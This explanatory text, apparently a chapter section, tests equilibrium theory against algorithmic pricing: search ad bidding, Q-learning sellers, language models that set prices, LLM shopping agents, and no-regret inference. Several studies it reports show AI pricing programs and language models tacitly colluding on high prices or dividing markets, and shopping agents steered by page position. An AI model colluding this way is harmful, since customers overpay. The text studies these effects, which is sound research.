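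Real bids did not always settle, however. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search terms about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The top advertisement typically changed after 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo. On Yahoo, two websites swapped the top place for "mesothelioma" 14 times in less than three hours, though the top advertisement for "car rent" hardly ever changed. Equilibrium theory therefore described the general level of prices better than it described advertisers' behaviour at any given moment.

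### Programs that learned to charge more

A search engine can change its rules when bidding goes wrong, but competing shops have no organiser who could do this, and each chooses its own pricing program. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two such programs learn by trial and error.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. After each choice, the program updates one entry:

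new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here *s* is the situation, defined by both sellers' last prices, *a* is the price the program chose, α controls how fast it learns, and δ is its discount factor, usually 0.95. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, so the table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and had no instructions to cooperate.

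Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

profit gain = (π − π*ᴺ*) / (π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*)

where π is the average profit the programs ended up with, π*ᴺ* is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and π*ᴹ* is the profit if a monopolist set both prices. The gain averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main version it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Learning was slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds.

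High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues argued that the programs had instead learned to punish each other for undercutting, like the hauliers who charge $4. They gave three main pieces of evidence. First, programs with no memory, which can't punish anyone, made only modest extra profits, as did programs that cared little about the future. Second, when the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. Third, in about half of the sessions in the main version, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's in the situations the programs actually reached.

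On this account, the rational model succeeded because two programs given no economic theory reached one of the equilibria that economists had described for firms that tacitly collude.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They also found high prices, and the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and tested the trained programs further.

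| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to raise its price instead of cutting it | The other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Play against a seller that charges a high price until undercut, then a low one for ever | 77 per cent of programs undercut it within four rounds |
| Pair up programs that had trained with different partners | Prices fell from 67 per cent of the way to the monopoly level to 13 per cent |
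| Calculate the most profitable strategy against the other program | It earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's own strategy |

Epivent and Lambin had already reported the first result. It doesn't rule out punishment, since a strategy could punish any departure from the agreed price. But in nine pairs out of ten, prices went back to the same point or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered whatever the disturbance. The researchers also wrote punishment strategies by hand and showed that these fitted in the same table, so the programs could have learned to punish properly but didn't.

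The last result matters most for the rational model, because a pair is not in equilibrium if a seller could earn 17.5 per cent more by changing its strategy. Only one of the 1,024 pairs was in equilibrium by this measure, compared with about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier study considered only a single price change followed by a return to the program's old strategy. They compared each program with the best complete plan, which might involve repeated undercutting. Their training also differed from the original, but when they trained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan still earned 10.4 per cent more on average.

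Other research makes it more plausible that the programs never discover that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices this way once they stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices among much simpler programs that cannot threaten each other. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), one study found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough.

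The evidence now favours incomplete learning as the explanation for these programs' high prices, at least when the programs have stopped learning. Customers overpay either way, but the explanation affects what might help them. If a high price depends on two programs having trained together, a new competitor can disrupt it. The disruption may not last, because Calvano and colleagues found that when programs were given new partners and kept learning, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered.

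The case also shows that a model of rational agents can predict the right price for the wrong reason. Someone who assumed that the programs were in a collusive equilibrium would have correctly predicted high prices, but would have wrongly expected that a clever competitor could not gain by undercutting them.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs so many trials that few firms could afford to train it on real customers. Language models can set prices without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same kind of market and instructed them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. They gave each model both sellers' past prices and its own past sales, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

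The models quickly reached prices well above the single-round equilibrium, and the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Both versions of the instructions told the model to focus on long-run profit, but one repeated this point while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The first version led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A perfectly rational seller would have priced differently only if it had learned something new about the market from the wording, and it would already know that lower prices can attract customers.

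Fish and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before choosing a price. Models given the first version of the instructions expressed more concern about starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about undercutting had the opposite effect. This is better evidence about motives than prices alone, and the models' reasoning does seem somewhat like that of the hauliers who charge $4. The researchers also found high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and similar results in first-price auctions.

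In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models acted as sellers and chose how much of several products to sell, rather than what to charge. They divided the market among themselves.

Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. When the game is played only once, the equilibrium price is close to cost. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in every pairing, for ten million rounds. One of these was UCB, which favours options whose value is still uncertain. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the equilibrium price, compared with five of the seven pairings with it. When two UCB programs played each other, they kept prices close to the maximum.

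Equilibrium theory therefore predicted well where most of these algorithms would end up, but not how long they would take to get there. Some could calculate from the rival's price what they would have earned at every other price, and two algorithms of this kind settled within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds.

When Bichler and colleagues replaced the algorithms with language models, the result depended on the setup. Models that were given the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. In another version, each model was given only a summary of past results and chose a probability for each possible price, and a program drew prices for the next 25 rounds from those probabilities. Two such sellers moved towards the competitive price.

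Mixed pairs behaved as neither equilibrium would predict. A model with access to past prices kept its price high, while a model without access to its rival's prices learned to charge somewhat less. The first model occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without ever settling. Knowing that a seller uses a certain language model and wants to maximise profit is evidently not enough to predict its prices.

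### Language models that buy

The buyers in these experiments always followed simple rules, but people increasingly let language models shop for them. Reusens and colleagues review early evidence on how such models choose. A 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents can concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that updating the model can substantially change each product's market share. A product's position on the page also affected whether agents bought it, and the positions that helped most differed between models. Another study found that nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options, influence models more than people.

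A rational shopper might use a product's position as a clue to its quality if the shop listed the best products first, but should ignore position if the shop ordered the page at random. A shopping agent that still prefers the top row will sometimes pay more for something its owner likes less, and a seller who knows this has a reason to pay for the top row instead of improving the product.

Such mistakes may also matter more in a market full of similar agents, because if millions of shoppers use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Reusens and colleagues treat this as an open question, and note that people can vary the agents by giving them different preferences or using different models.

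### Learning without regret

Economists can make a weaker assumption than equilibrium. They can suppose that, over time, an agent does about as well as it would have done by repeating the best single action. The shortfall is the agent's regret. Over *T* rounds, its average regret is

R = max over actions *a* of [ (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*a*, *r*ₜ) ] − (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is what the agent did in round *t*, *r*ₜ is what its rivals did, and *u* is its payoff. An agent has no regret in this sense if R falls to zero, or below it, as the number of rounds grows. Cepheus used a related kind of regret to improve its poker strategy. The assumption doesn't require the agent to know what its rivals want, or the rivals to settle down.

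Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos used this idea in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) to infer what clicks were worth to advertisers in Microsoft's search auctions. A researcher can estimate from the search engine's records how many clicks an advertiser would have received with a different bid, and at what price. Suppose one week's records show the following.

| Bidding | Clicks | Total cost |
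|---|---|---|
| What the advertiser did | 100 | $100 |
| A constant low bid | 60 | $30 |
| A constant high bid | 150 | $225 |

Let *v* be the value of a click to the advertiser. If it has no regret about the low bid, then 100*v* − 100 is at least 60*v* − 30, so *v* is at least $1.75. If it has no regret about the high bid, then 100*v* − 100 is at least 150*v* − 225, so *v* is at most $2.50. If the researcher allows for imperfect learning by assuming the advertiser might have lost up to $10 that week through poor bidding, the range widens to between $1.50 and $2.70. The data therefore identify only a range of values for each amount of regret. An advertiser that bids too little may look the same as one that places a low value on clicks.

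This method is better than assuming equilibrium when advertisers are still learning or conditions keep changing. An equilibrium model would treat every bid as the best response to the other bids, even if the advertiser had raised it only as an experiment. The no-regret assumption requires only that such experiments do not cost much on average. It is most plausible when an agent takes part in many similar auctions and can see the results. It is less plausible soon after an agent enters a market, because some of the algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

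But the assumption permits some strange outcomes. Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper of two sellers, or picks one at random if their prices are equal. The product costs nothing to make, and prices are in whole dollars. Each day both sellers charge the same price, which is $2 on half of all days, $4 on a quarter and $8 on a quarter. The average price is $4, so each seller earns $2 a day on average. A seller that charged a constant price instead could earn at most $1.75 a day, by charging $7 and winning the customer only on the $8 days. Neither seller therefore has any regret, although neither could earn more than $1 a day in any equilibrium of a single day's competition.

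A stricter test, which requires sellers to have no swap regret, rules this out. A seller has what computer scientists call swap regret if it would have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Each seller could have charged $7 whenever it charged $8, and would have earned $7 on those days instead of $4 on average. Bichler and colleagues explain that in markets of this kind, two sellers with no swap regret must end up near the competitive price, whereas two sellers with no ordinary regret need not. A guarantee of no regret may also depend on conditions that a market doesn't meet. For example, UCB is guaranteed to have no regret when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but a rival that is also learning keeps changing that distribution.

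Both kinds of regret also ignore how rivals would have reacted, because they compare what an agent did with what it could have done if its rivals had behaved as they did. The hauliers who charge $4 for fear of a price war each earn $18 a day. If its rival had kept charging $4, either could have earned $24 by charging $3, so each has a regret of $6 a day, even though neither could gain by undercutting once its rival reacted. Some of the language models that Bichler and colleagues studied also passed up a profitable price cut because they predicted that their rival would respond.

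A researcher who wrongly assumed that the hauliers had no regret would misjudge their costs. If carrying a parcel costs *c*, a haulier earns 6 × (4 − *c*) a day and would have earned 12 × (3 − *c*) by undercutting. Undercutting would have been no more profitable only if *c* is $2 or more. The researcher would therefore conclude that carrying a parcel costs at least twice as much as it really does, and might see nothing wrong with the price.
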